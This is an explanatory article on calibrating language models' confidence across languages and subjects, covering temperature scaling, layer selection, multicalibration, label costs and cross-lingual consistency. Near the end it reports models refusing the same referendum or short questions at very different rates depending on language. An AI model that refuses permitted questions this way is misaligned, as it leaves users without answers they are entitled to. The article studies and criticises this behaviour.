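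Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example for topics in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*. They fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU exam. With graded questions, this lowered the average ECE from 23.7 to 9.7 points for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, and from 12.9 to 8.4 for Llama 3 with 70 billion. They compared these results with the uncorrected models, so the results don't show how much a single temperature for all subjects would have helped.

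Some of the remaining error may be due to chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 75% confidence, the share it gets right will differ from 75% by about 11 points on average. A test on one subject can easily have only ten answers in a confidence bin.

### Choosing layers for each language

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Normally, only the last layer's result goes on to the output step, which turns it into probabilities. Zhou and colleagues applied the same output step to the earlier layers, to see how much probability each would give to the model's final answer $\hat y$:

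$$\mathrm{Conf}_\ell(x) = \big[\mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell)\big]_{\hat y}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the internal representation at layer $\ell$, and $W$ turns it into a score for every token. In English, Llama's calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best a few layers earlier and then got worse. Zhou and colleagues think the last layers specialise in English output, which makes confidence less well calibrated in other languages.

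Their method, LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble), starts with graded questions in a language $k$. It calculates the ECE at every layer and keeps the layers that do better than the last one, $L$:

$$G^{(k)} = \{\ell : \mathrm{ECE}_\ell^{(k)} < \mathrm{ECE}_L^{(k)}\}$$

The corrected confidence is the average over those layers. The developer can then fit a temperature or an isotonic curve to that average, again separately for each language. The model's answer still comes from the last layer, and the method needs no retraining.

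The table gives the results on new exam questions, averaged over the 15 languages.

| Source of the confidence | Llama 3.1: ECE | AUROC | Aya: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4 | 64.1% | 24.4 | 68.3% |
| Last layer, shared temperature | 23.4 | 64.1% | 15.4 | 68.3% |
| Last layer, shared isotonic curve | 20.2 | 63.5% | 9.2 | 68.1% |
| One set of layers for all languages | 11.8 | 73.9% | 13.1 | 68.6% |
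| LACE | 6.0 | 72.9% | 11.4 | 68.4% |
| LACE, temperature per language | 4.3 | 73.4% | 4.9 | 68.5% |
| LACE, isotonic curve per language | 3.1 | 69.1% | 3.5 | 67.1% |

The fall from 22.4 to 3.1 points overstates what choosing layers achieves. Zhou and colleagues fitted the last layer's corrections once, on all languages together, but fitted LACE's corrections separately for each language. They don't report the obvious comparison, the last layer with a separate temperature for each language, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from choosing layers and how much from treating each language separately.

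A temperature barely changes the ranking of answers within a language, but LACE raised Llama's average AUROC by 9 points. The earlier layers must therefore contain information about correctness that the last layer's confidence lacks. Aya's AUROC hardly changed, so separate temperatures on the last layer might have worked just as well for that model. AUROC doesn't depend on bins, so the doubts about how Zhou and colleagues calculated ECE don't apply to it.

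Choosing layers by language accounts for less than half of LACE's gain in Llama before any further correction. Using one set of layers for all languages lowered the ECE from 22.4 to 11.8 points, and choosing layers for each language lowered it to 6.0.

The isotonic version has the lowest ECE, but its curve gives many answers the same confidence, which makes them harder to rank. For Llama, the version with temperatures had a higher AUROC and a better Brier score than the isotonic version (0.197 compared with 0.205). LACE also worked on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where it lowered ECE from 23.5 to 6.1 points and raised AUROC from 65.2% to 79.4%.

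Results on school mathematics suggest that choosing a layer sometimes works much like choosing a temperature. For confidence based on the gap between the two most likely tokens, the best layer was 29 or 30 in Spanish, German and Russian, where Llama got 53% to 55% of the problems right. The best layer was 27 or 28 in French, Thai and Japanese, where accuracy was 41% to 45%, and 23 in Bengali, where accuracy was 18%. Earlier layers spread their probability more widely, so moving to an earlier layer lowers confidence in an overconfident model, and the best layers were earliest in the languages that needed the largest reduction.

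LACE needs the language of each question, but mistakes in identifying it do little harm. When Zhou and colleagues gave 20% of the questions the wrong language, Llama's ECE rose only from 6.0 to 6.3 points. Changing the type of question matters more. When the layers were chosen using reading comprehension questions, ECE on exam questions fell from 22.2 to 15.6 points, much less than when they were chosen using other exam questions. The main experiments used 1,000 graded questions per language, although 500 gave nearly the same layers.

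Zhou and colleagues also built a version that doesn't need to know the language. For each answer, a small classifier uses the confidence of all the layers to select one layer. On mathematics, this lowered the average ECE from 35.5 to 19.3 points, almost the same as LACE's 19.1. On factual questions, it reached only 23.5 points, compared with 24.4 for the last layer and 20.8 for LACE.

Calibration in English got worse in both tests. With the classifier, English ECE rose from 14.8 to 20.1 points on mathematics and from 15.5 to 22.0 on factual questions, and LACE also made English calibration worse. The tests had only 100 questions per language for choosing layers and checking the result, so the choice of layers may reflect chance patterns. The classifier also learned from graded answers in the same languages it was tested on, so the results show that a developer can do without a language label,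 but not that the method works in a new language.

### Multicalibration for overlapping groups

If a developer has one temperature for Hindi and another for medicine, it isn't clear which to use for a Hindi question about insulin, which belongs to both groups. Xue and colleagues' results for Thai also suggest that one correction for a language won't suit every subject in that language. Multicalibration handles such overlaps by requiring confidence to match accuracy within every listed group at once.

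Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, set out a formal version. Let $f(x)$ be the confidence in an answer, let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, and let $g(x)$ be 1 if the answer belongs to group $g$. The group's calibration error is

$$K_2(f,g) = \sum_v \Pr[f(x)=v \mid g(x)=1]\,\Big(v - \mathbb{E}\big[y \mid f(x)=v,\ g(x)=1\big]\Big)^2$$

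This is similar to an ECE calculated within the group, except that it squares the gaps. If $\mu(g)$ is the group's share of all answers, the confidence is multicalibrated to within $\alpha$ when every group satisfies

$$K_2(f,g) \le \frac{\alpha}{\mu(g)}$$

Dividing by $\mu(g)$ allows larger errors for smaller groups. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, confidence can be off by about 4.5 points (the square root of 0.002) for a language that accounts for half the answers, and by about 32 points for one that accounts for 1%. A developer could therefore truthfully describe a model as multicalibrated for Kinyarwanda even if the model's confidence in that language were badly wrong. Taking the same number of graded answers from each language would remove this imbalance.

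To reach multicalibration, the developer repeats a simple repair:

1. For every group and every confidence value $v$, find the share $u$ of those answers that are right.
2. Multiply the squared gap $(v-u)^2$ by the share of all answers affected.
3. Take the combination with the largest result, and change its confidence from $v$ to $u$.
4. Stop when every group is within the tolerance.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all at 80% confidence, and the developer lists two groups, Hindi and medicine.

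| Answers | Number | Share right | Start | After repair 1 | After repair 2 | After repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, medical | 100 | 40% | 80% | 62.5% | 40% | 40% |
| Hindi, other subjects | 300 | 70% | 80% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 70% |
| Other languages, medical | 200 | 85% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Other languages, other subjects | 400 | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The Hindi answers have the largest weighted gap between confidence and accuracy. They are right 62.5% of the time overall, so the first repair lowers their confidence to 62.5%. The medical answers now at 62.5% are the Hindi ones, and only 40% of them are right, so the second repair lowers them to 40%. The remaining Hindi answers are then too low, and the third repair raises them to 70%. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, the loop then stops because the 5-point error in the other medical answers is small enough.

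The loop found the problem with Hindi medical answers although nobody had listed them as a group. That won't always happen, since opposite errors inside a group can cancel out. The loop also left confidence 10 points too low on the remaining 400 answers, because they belong to neither group. Adding a group that contains all answers would expose that error.

Each repair lowers the Brier score by exactly the amount calculated in step 2. In the example, the three repairs lower it by about 0.019 in total. The score can't go below zero, so the loop can make only a limited number of sizeable repairs.

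### Topics compared with signs of doubt

Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to topics. Fedorova and colleagues build on this work by adding groups based on the model's written reasoning. Another language model reads the reasoning and checks for features such as expressions of uncertainty, corrections of earlier claims or consideration of several plausible answers. Each feature defines a group.

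In one example, computer security answers had confidence between 70% and 80% after a correction by topic. Their average confidence was 76.1% and their accuracy was 74.7%, so the group seemed well calibrated. But the model was right only 50.0% of the time when it had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% of the time otherwise, at nearly the same confidence. The published percentages imply that there were about 34 answers in the less accurate group and 53 in the other. With so few answers, the exact gap is uncertain, though it is too large to be only chance.

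The full test used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers to two exam collections and two sets of factual questions. The table gives Brier scores on new questions, and lower scores are better.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One shared curve | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
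| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

The shared curve brought the largest improvement on every test. Correcting by topic lowered the score by a further 7% to 23%, and adding the reasoning groups lowered it by another 4.5% to 15%. On three of the four tests, the signs of doubt in the reasoning were more useful than the topic. Correcting by reasoning alone improved calibration within topics compared with the shared curve, even though it never used the topic labels.

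A developer can therefore still correct the model's confidence on a question that is hard to classify. Wavering between two answers can be a warning whether the question is about nutrition or geography. The developer needs the model's written reasoning, which a product may hide from outsiders, and graded answers to questions like those users will ask. The study covers one fairly small model and varies the topic but not the language, so it doesn't show whether the same signs of doubt work when a model reasons in Swahili.

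### Using the base model in place of graded answers

Because base models are usually better calibrated than their tuned versions, Luo and colleagues use the base model as a guide. They run both models on ungraded questions from the target subject, keep those where both choose the same answer, and find the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau>0}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_{\text{base}} = \hat y_{\text{tuned}}\}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{tuned}}/\tau)\big)\Big]$$

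Luo and colleagues drop the questions on which the two models disagree because the base model's confidence applies only to its own answer. Suppose the base model gives A 60% and B 15%, while the tuned model chooses B because it learned the right answer in post-training. Matching the two models' confidence would pull the tuned model's confidence in B down towards 15%. With four options, the preferred one stays at or above 25% at any temperature, so the fit tends to raise the temperature without limit, which makes the model underconfident on all questions. They present this as a general rule, but it fails when the tuned model ranks A a close second.

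On MMLU, again with one temperature per subject, the method did about as well as graded questions.

| Average ECE over 57 subjects | Uncorrected | Temperature from graded questions | Temperature from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 16.4 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 23.7 | 9.7 | 8.6 |
| Yi 1.5, 34 billion | 16.2 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 12.9 | 8.4 | 7.8 |

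The base model could match or beat graded questions partly because each subject had few graded questions. The base model also doesn't have to be the one the tuned model was built from. Luo and colleagues used the base version of Gemma 3 to lower the ECE of GPT-4o, a closed model, from 21.2 to 7.0 points on medical exam questions. Base models from two other families lowered it to about 8 points. The method still requires the closed model's probabilities for each option, which many products don't provide.

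A follow-up, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, also uses the questions on which the models disagree. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two models layer by layer, found where their predictions split most sharply, and measured how the tuned model's preference for its answer developed from that layer on. They then chose a temperature that made this pattern more like the base model's. On MMLU, the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 10.8 points to 2.9, compared with 7.8 for the earlier method and 1.5 with graded questions. The advantage over the earlier method was only 1 to 2 points for Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Fitting the temperature requires access to the internal layers of both models, so outsiders can't use the method on a closed model.

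Both studies varied the subject but not the language. The approach could suit languages with few graded questions, but only if the base model is calibrated in those languages. Two of the three base models that Huang and colleagues tested were poorly calibrated on the harder of their multilingual exams, so a developer who used those two models on that exam would copy their calibration errors.

### Training on another language

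Instead of borrowing from another model, a developer can borrow from another language. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal representations whether its answer was right. The probe takes a weighted average of the representations $h_\ell$ at all layers and turns it into a probability:

$$\hat p = \sigma\Big(v \cdot \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell + b\Big)$$

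Training sets the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$, the direction $v$ and the constant $b$. The probe was trained on graded French answers and tested in five other languages without further training. The table shows the results for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, on factual questions and on exam questions rewritten without answer options. The probe took its reading at the end of the model's answer.

| Language | Factual questions: AUROC | ECE | Exam questions: AUROC | ECE |
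|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (used in training) | 82% | 12 | 78% | 16 |
| Spanish | 82% | 20 | 74% | 21 |
| English | 70% | 22 | 72% | 24 |
| Polish | 73% | 24 | 75% | 27 |
| Russian | 80% | 16 | 72% | 42 |
| Japanese | 64% | 16 | 72% | 31 |

The probe still separated right answers from wrong ones in the other languages, so the model must represent something about correctness in a similar way across them. When Kyriakou and colleagues removed layers from the probe one group at a time, removing the middle layers had the largest effect. This fits the idea that multilingual models share representations across languages in those layers.

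The confidence values carried over much less well. Outside French, the probe's ECE averaged about 20 points on the factual questions and 29 on the exam questions. Giving every answer 0% confidence would have produced a lower ECE, 17 and 26 points averaged over the six languages, because Qwen3 got few of these questions right. Reading the model's state just before it started to answer reduced the probe's ECE to about 13 and 21 points, but usually made the ranking worse.

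Kyriakou and colleagues found that calibration carried over best between languages in which the model had similar accuracy. This makes sense, because a probe trained where 27% of answers are right will learn to give confidence scores that average about 27%. But the results for the French probe don't follow the pattern closely. On the exam questions, accuracy was 27% in French, 22% in Russian and 40% in English, yet the probe's ECE was much higher in Russian than in English. If the probe was too confident in Russian at every confidence level, its average confidence there was about 64%. The 5-point difference in accuracy between French and Russian can't explain that, so the change in language must also have shifted the probe's output. A small set of graded Russian answers could reveal the shift, but transferring a probe was supposed to make such answers unnecessary.

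The probe isn't always the best way to rank answers. On the Japanese factual questions, ordinary token probabilities had an AUROC of 81%, compared with the probe's 64%, although the token probabilities had an ECE of 56 points. The languages tested were all fairly well resourced, and Kyriakou and colleagues expect the probe to do worse in languages that are less represented in training or less similar to the one it learned from.

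They also point out that earlier multilingual studies, including one by Yang and colleagues from 2023, relied on data in the target language or prompts written for that language to improve confidence estimates. Translated examples could provide such data cheaply, but a developer would also have to check the translated answers.

### Reasoning or checking in English

Telling a model to "think in English" can also help, without any new graded answers. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which this instruction improved output in other languages, possibly because many models already work with English-like representations in their middle layers. But better answers aren't necessarily better calibrated. If accuracy in Thai rises from 40% to 55% and confidence rises from 80% to 95%, the model is still overconfident by 40 percentage points.

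A developer can instead keep the model's original answer and ask the model about it in English. Zhou and colleagues did this with a follow-up question, which worked better in mathematics than on factual questions. The follow-up changes only the confidence score, whereas reasoning in English can change the answer itself, so a developer who switches a model to English reasoning would have to refit any earlier temperature on the new answers.

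### What the user reads

Temperature scaling scales all the options' scores by the same factor, so the preferred option stays the same and accuracy doesn't change. The temperature setting that many products offer affects how the model picks each token, so it can change the text. In calibration, the developer applies the temperature only when calculating the confidence.

Suppose a model tells a Tamil speaker that a medicine is "certainly" safe with alcohol. A correction for Tamil lowers the model's confidence score from 95% to 60%, but the sentence still contains "certainly". The user is no better informed unless the product uses the new score.

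The product could display a warning or withhold the answer, as Fedorova and colleagues suggest for answers that are likely to be invented or unsafe. It could also pass uncertain answers to a person. Luo and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on medical questions and found that answers above a given confidence were more accurate after their correction. The correction lowered the model's confidence without adding to its medical knowledge, so fewer answers passed the threshold.

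A developer could change "certainly" to "probably" by having the model rewrite its answer to fit the corrected score. Otherwise, the developer has to train the model, for example by rewarding accurate stated confidence. Label smoothing during fine-tuning changes the model's probabilities directly, but it doesn't ensure that the wording changes with them. With either rewriting or training, the developer would still need to check the wording in each language.

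## What prevents this from being done for every language and subject?

The biggest obstacle is the number of graded answers required. Correcting a model's confidence separately for every combination of 100 languages and 57 subjects would take millions of them, and for many combinations few people are qualified to write or grade the questions. Treating languages and subjects as overlapping groups takes far fewer answers, but it can miss errors specific to one combination, such as contract law in Tamil. Some subjects also have no agreed answers to grade against, and experts disagree about whether a model should give the same answer in every language.

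### The cost of grading every combination

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model is right about pharmacology in Polish. It grades a random sample of $n$ answers. To get within 5 percentage points of the true accuracy $p$ in 95% of such samples, it needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{0.05^2}$$

The number of answers needed is highest, at 385, when the model is right half the time. At 90% accuracy, 139 would be enough, but a developer that doesn't know the accuracy in advance has to plan for 385.

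| What the developer measures | Calculation | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in one combination | 385 | 385 |
| Accuracy in 100 languages × 57 subjects | 5,700 × 385 | about 2.2 million |
| Accuracy at ten confidence levels in each | 57,000 × 385 | about 22 million |

The last row matters because a model can be overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60% in the same subject.

These figures hold only if the questions resemble those users ask, graders make no mistakes, and the model uses all ten confidence levels often enough. If only 2% of its answers fall in one level, it has to answer 19,250 questions to produce 385 there, although the developer needn't grade the rest. Even with 385 graded answers at each level, about 285 of the 5,700 accuracy estimates would be off by more than 5 points through chance alone.

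Each new model gives new answers, which have to be graded. For multiple-choice questions, a program can reuse the old answer key, at least until the questions leak into training data. Open-ended answers need fresh grading for each model.

A large developer could pay for this. If a specialist takes two minutes per answer and earns $50 an hour, 2.2 million answers cost about $3.7 million and 22 million cost about $37 million. In health alone, OpenAI's physicians have already given feedback on its models' answers more than 600,000 times, over a quarter of the lower total. A university team could hardly afford either sum, and no developer could quickly find specialists in 57 subjects who speak Fijian, whatever its budget.

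Better statistical methods can reduce the number of labels needed for the ten confidence levels. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes fitting a smooth curve to the graded answers before sorting the results into levels. With $B$ levels and a permitted error of $\epsilon$, the number of labels grows as $1/\epsilon^2 + B$, compared with $B/\epsilon^2$ for estimating each level separately. For ten levels and an error of 5 points, that is 410 labels compared with 4,000, leaving out constant factors. The saving depends on choosing a suitably shaped curve. In the experiments in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021), this method did slightly better than separate estimates when labels were scarce and slightly worse when they were plentiful. Checking the result can still take many labels, because the simplest estimate of the remaining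 error needs more of them as the number of levels grows.

A developer could also start from a language it has already calibrated. According to *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023), adapting a calibrated classifier takes far fewer labels than starting again, as long as only the proportions of the outcomes have changed. For example, a language model could give more wrong answers in Dutch than in German, but its confidence in right answers would need to have the same spread in both languages, and so would its confidence in wrong answers. Kyriakou and colleagues' results in Russian suggest that this condition can fail even between well-resourced languages.

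### What overlapping groups save and what they miss

If the developer treats 100 languages and 57 subjects as 157 groups, each graded answer counts twice, once for its language and once for its subject. With 385 answers per language, spread evenly over the subjects, the developer needs 38,500 answers in total, which gives each subject about 675. Collecting 385 answers per language at each of ten confidence levels would take 385,000. Both totals are 57 times smaller than if every combination of language and subject were a separate group. Multicalibration, which corrects one group after another, can work with overlapping groups like these.

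The smaller sample has only about seven answers for each combination, too few to reveal an error in any one of them. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is asked the same number of questions in each of four combinations. The table shows how often it is right.

| | Law | Medicine | Both subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Tamil | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Both languages | 80% | 80% | 80% |

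Each language and each subject looks perfectly calibrated on its own, so multicalibration has nothing to correct, even though confidence is off by 10 points in every combination of language and subject. Real errors are unlikely to cancel out this exactly, but Xue and colleagues' results for Thai suggest that some combinations need their own correction. A developer could add the most important combinations as extra groups. For example, medicine in 20 languages would need 7,700 graded answers, or 77,000 with ten confidence levels.

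*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, in theory, the number of labels needed to calibrate a model across groups grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^3$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for calibration without groups. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about eight times as many labels instead of four. Adding groups takes relatively few extra labels because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from 157 groups to 1,570 would raise it by less than half.

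Like the definition that Fedorova and colleagues use, this result weights errors by group size, so it guarantees little for small groups. If 100 languages are equally common, each can add at most 0.01 to the weighted error, so every language would meet a tolerance of 0.05 even if the model's confidence when answering in that language were completely wrong. To guarantee an error of at most 5 points within each language, the tolerance would have to be 100 times smaller, which would require a million times as many labels at the $1/\epsilon^3$ rate. The theorem covers the worst case, and real languages and subjects probably need fewer labels, so the direct count of 385 answers per group is more useful for planning.

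### Too few tests and too few graders

Good questions are hard to find outside English, for example in medicine. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, reviewed existing tests and found that most are translations that keep the original answers. Two translate a Spanish medical licensing exam and use the Spanish doctors' answers in every language, without consulting doctors in other countries. One Japanese test uses English answers because the existing Japanese datasets were too small. Datasets in Kinyarwanda are unlikely to be large enough either.

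In one of the better projects, described by Bui and colleagues, board-certified ophthalmologists each wrote questions in their native language, producing parallel sets in seven languages. That project covers one medical specialty, while the full plan covers 57 subjects in 100 languages. The shortage also affects more basic research. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026), a study of small bilingual models, notes that Chinese and Dutch remain the main languages besides English in its field's tests.

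A perfectly translated test can still have the wrong answers for the people who use it. Bui and colleagues cite Dey and colleagues' 2025 study of a chatbot that gives Indian women information on sexual and reproductive health. Graded by HealthBench's criteria, the chatbot lost points for dietary advice suited to India because it didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States. It also lost points for breastfeeding advice that left out American federal law.

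Collecting more answers doesn't fix a faulty answer key. Suppose a model is 80% confident and right 80% of the time, but a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong. Its measured accuracy will be between 72% and 74%, depending on how often its mistakes match the key's. A developer that trusted the test would lower the model's confidence to about 73%, making a calibrated model underconfident.

### Questions that fit no group or have no agreed answer

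A Tamil speaker might ask about insulin in Tamil written in Latin letters, with the medical terms in English. Neither the Tamil correction nor the English one was fitted on such questions. One hundred languages form 4,950 pairs, so collecting 385 answers for each pair would add 1.9 million answers, before any division by subject. One sample per pair may not represent every community either. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* points out that how people switch between languages varies considerably with the person and the social setting. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, mislabelling the language of a fifth of the questions did little harm, but each question was still in a single language.

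Questions that span several topics are easier to handle, because multicalibration allows groups to overlap. If nobody has labelled the topics, Fedorova and colleagues' method can group questions by similarity.

Calibration is harder where experts disagree about what is right. Bui and colleagues compare guidelines for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. The American guideline combines bone density with a risk calculator that uses about 10 variables, while the tool in German-speaking countries uses bone density, age, gender and about 50 others. The two could lead to different advice for the same patient. Many decisions about treatment have no single correct answer, but Bui and colleagues go too far in concluding that medical questions rarely have one, since a drug works the same way in different countries.

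When a question has no single right answer, a developer can sometimes give it one by naming the guideline the answer should follow. The developer could also match the model's confidence to the share of specialists who would accept the answer. Neither approach helps much with a question like whether a country should raise its minimum wage. An 80% chance of being right has no clear meaning there, so a developer can only adjust how the model presents the arguments.

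### Confidence that changes with the wording

A correction fitted with one set of instructions may not suit another. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 models. They kept each question fixed but varied the instructions in ten ways, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They compared the model's confidence across instructions that led to the same answer.

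On two of the four sets of questions, the average standard deviation ranged from 1 to 11 points, depending on the method. For token probabilities, it was 5 to 6 points, about as large as the error the developer is trying to rule out. Shifts in both directions may cancel out over many questions, but if one instruction raises confidence on all of them, the developer has to fit the correction again.

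Stated confidence varied by only 1 to 2 points, but this stability doesn't show that the model was well calibrated. A model that gave 95% confidence for every answer would be perfectly stable regardless of its accuracy. On one of the two sets, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 61 points.

Most methods did worse when the answer changed. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in one attempt and Canberra in the next, its confidence should change, because at least one answer is wrong. But stated confidence differed only 3 to 7 points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Ordinary calibration measures can miss this failure. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a method that ignored the answer and reported only how easy the question was had an ECE of 1 point and an AUROC of 83%.

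All of these tests were in English, so they don't show how much confidence changes when someone translates the question.

### Competition between languages

Adding languages to a model can make it worse at the ones it already has, because they all share a limited number of parameters. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured it in 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They describe the loss in a given language as

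$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training text in that language, and the other symbols are fitted constants. They found $\phi = 0.11$, so more languages require a somewhat larger model. They also found $\psi = -0.04$, so each language needs slightly less text of its own, because it benefits from the others.

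To go from 25 to 100 languages without a loss in quality, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, or about 3.8 times the computation. Each language could have 32% less text than before. Longpre and colleagues call the effect of limited model capacity mild. But their calculation assumes the same amount of text for every language, and the web doesn't have that much text in Fijian.

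Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) found even less competition in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages and kept English at 40% of the data. When the other languages had their natural shares of web text, the loss in English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When small languages got extra weight, it rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the harm to limited capacity and noisy text in small languages, not to the number of languages itself. But a small language's natural share is tiny, so their result shows that a model can include many languages with little effect on its English, not that it serves those languages well.

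Later studies also suggest that larger models are hurt less by adding languages. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) found that adding languages lowered the scores of models that read text as images, even when each language kept the same amount of data, but using a larger model more than made up for the loss. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) covers post-training, where much of the tuning for individual languages would happen. More training languages generally helped or made no difference, and performance clearly fell only in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on one of two tasks. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity needed to represent languages well has to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages, although its experiments still found a penalty.

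Multilingual models may still be worse at particular skills. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) found that they were consistently worse than single-language models at telling apart the senses of a word, in both English and Spanish.

Competition is therefore a reason to be careful when retraining a small model for many languages. It doesn't prevent developers from correcting confidence scores after training, because 5,700 separate temperatures are single numbers stored outside the model.

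### Should answers depend on the language?

Even a developer with all the labels it needed would still have to decide which answers should differ between languages. Local adjustment can fit an answer to the user's law, health system and customs, but it can also give two people different facts or warnings because one asked in French and the other in German.

Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in medicine, language technology and anthropology in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model should give the same answer in every language or adapt its answers to the culture of each language. At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country preferred adaptation. Medical professionals were split. In Germany, 65% wanted the same answer in every language, while in the United States, 57% preferred adaptation. The survey may exaggerate the disagreement because it offered only these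 two positions and didn't separate medical content from the way a model communicates it. Someone could want the same drug doses in every language but a different bedside manner. Bui and colleagues also found no research on which approach leaves patients better off.

There is little to dispute about plain facts. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models on the same trivia questions in six languages. Larger models were more accurate, but several with more than 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others. These differences are errors, because translating a trivia question doesn't change its answer.

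Some inconsistency has little to do with language. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) found that models contradict themselves more often on rarer facts, and that answers vary more from one attempt to the next in lower-resource languages. If a model has the same usual answer in two languages but gives it only 80% of the time in each, both answers will match it in only 64% of comparisons. A developer should therefore first check how often the model agrees with itself in one language. Accuracy also affects consistency, since a model that is always right is always consistent. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) accounts for this by comparing consistency separately for pairs of answers that are both right, both wrong, or one of each.

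Political questions have no correct answer, but Swiss referendums are an unusually clean test of whether models answer consistently across languages. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models the official summaries of 48 federal referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and told them to vote yes or no. The same law would apply to every voter, so local law can't justify a different answer in each language.

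| Model | Same vote in all four languages | Yes votes in German | Yes votes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 48% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 82% |

Mistral's 82% is based on only about 28 votes, because it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. Grok's consistency is less impressive than it looks, because it voted no so often in every language that its votes would have matched about 61% of the time by chance. GPT-5.4 may have memorized some results, which would make its answers more consistent. Its German votes matched the real outcome in 97.9% of the referendums. Barmettler considers the language comparison unaffected by memorization, which is plausible for the inconsistent models but less so for GPT-5.4.

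The differences did not follow the real voting gap between German- and French-speaking Switzerland, so there is no sign that the models were adapting to local opinion, though 48 votes are too few to rule it out. Gemini 3.1 Pro also refused some languages more than others, declining 98% of the short questions in German and 54% of the same questions in Romansh.

| What differs between languages | Error or defensible? | Reason |
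|---|---|---|
| A date, or how a drug works | Error | The facts are the same everywhere |
| Advice on cancer screening | Defensible if the user's country is known | National guidelines differ |
| A vote on the same federal law | Error | Every voter faces the same proposal |
| Refusal of the same question | Error, unless a local law requires it | Language alone is no reason to withhold an answer |
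| Politeness and style | Defensible | Customs differ, and the facts can stay the same |
| Expressed confidence | Defensible if accuracy differs | Calibration requires it |

*Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025) describes a way to sort such cases automatically. A language model compares two answers and classifies them as agreeing, contradicting each other or differing for cultural reasons, unless it has too little information to tell. People would still need to check these classifications, because a model could mislabel a mistake as a cultural difference.

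Language is also a poor guide to the user's country. As Bui and colleagues point out, a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. A model that adapts its medical advice to the user's country should use the person's location, or ask for it. OpenAI's localisation policy lets tone vary but not the substance of the facts. This is compatible with country-specific advice if the answer makes clear which country's rules it describes.

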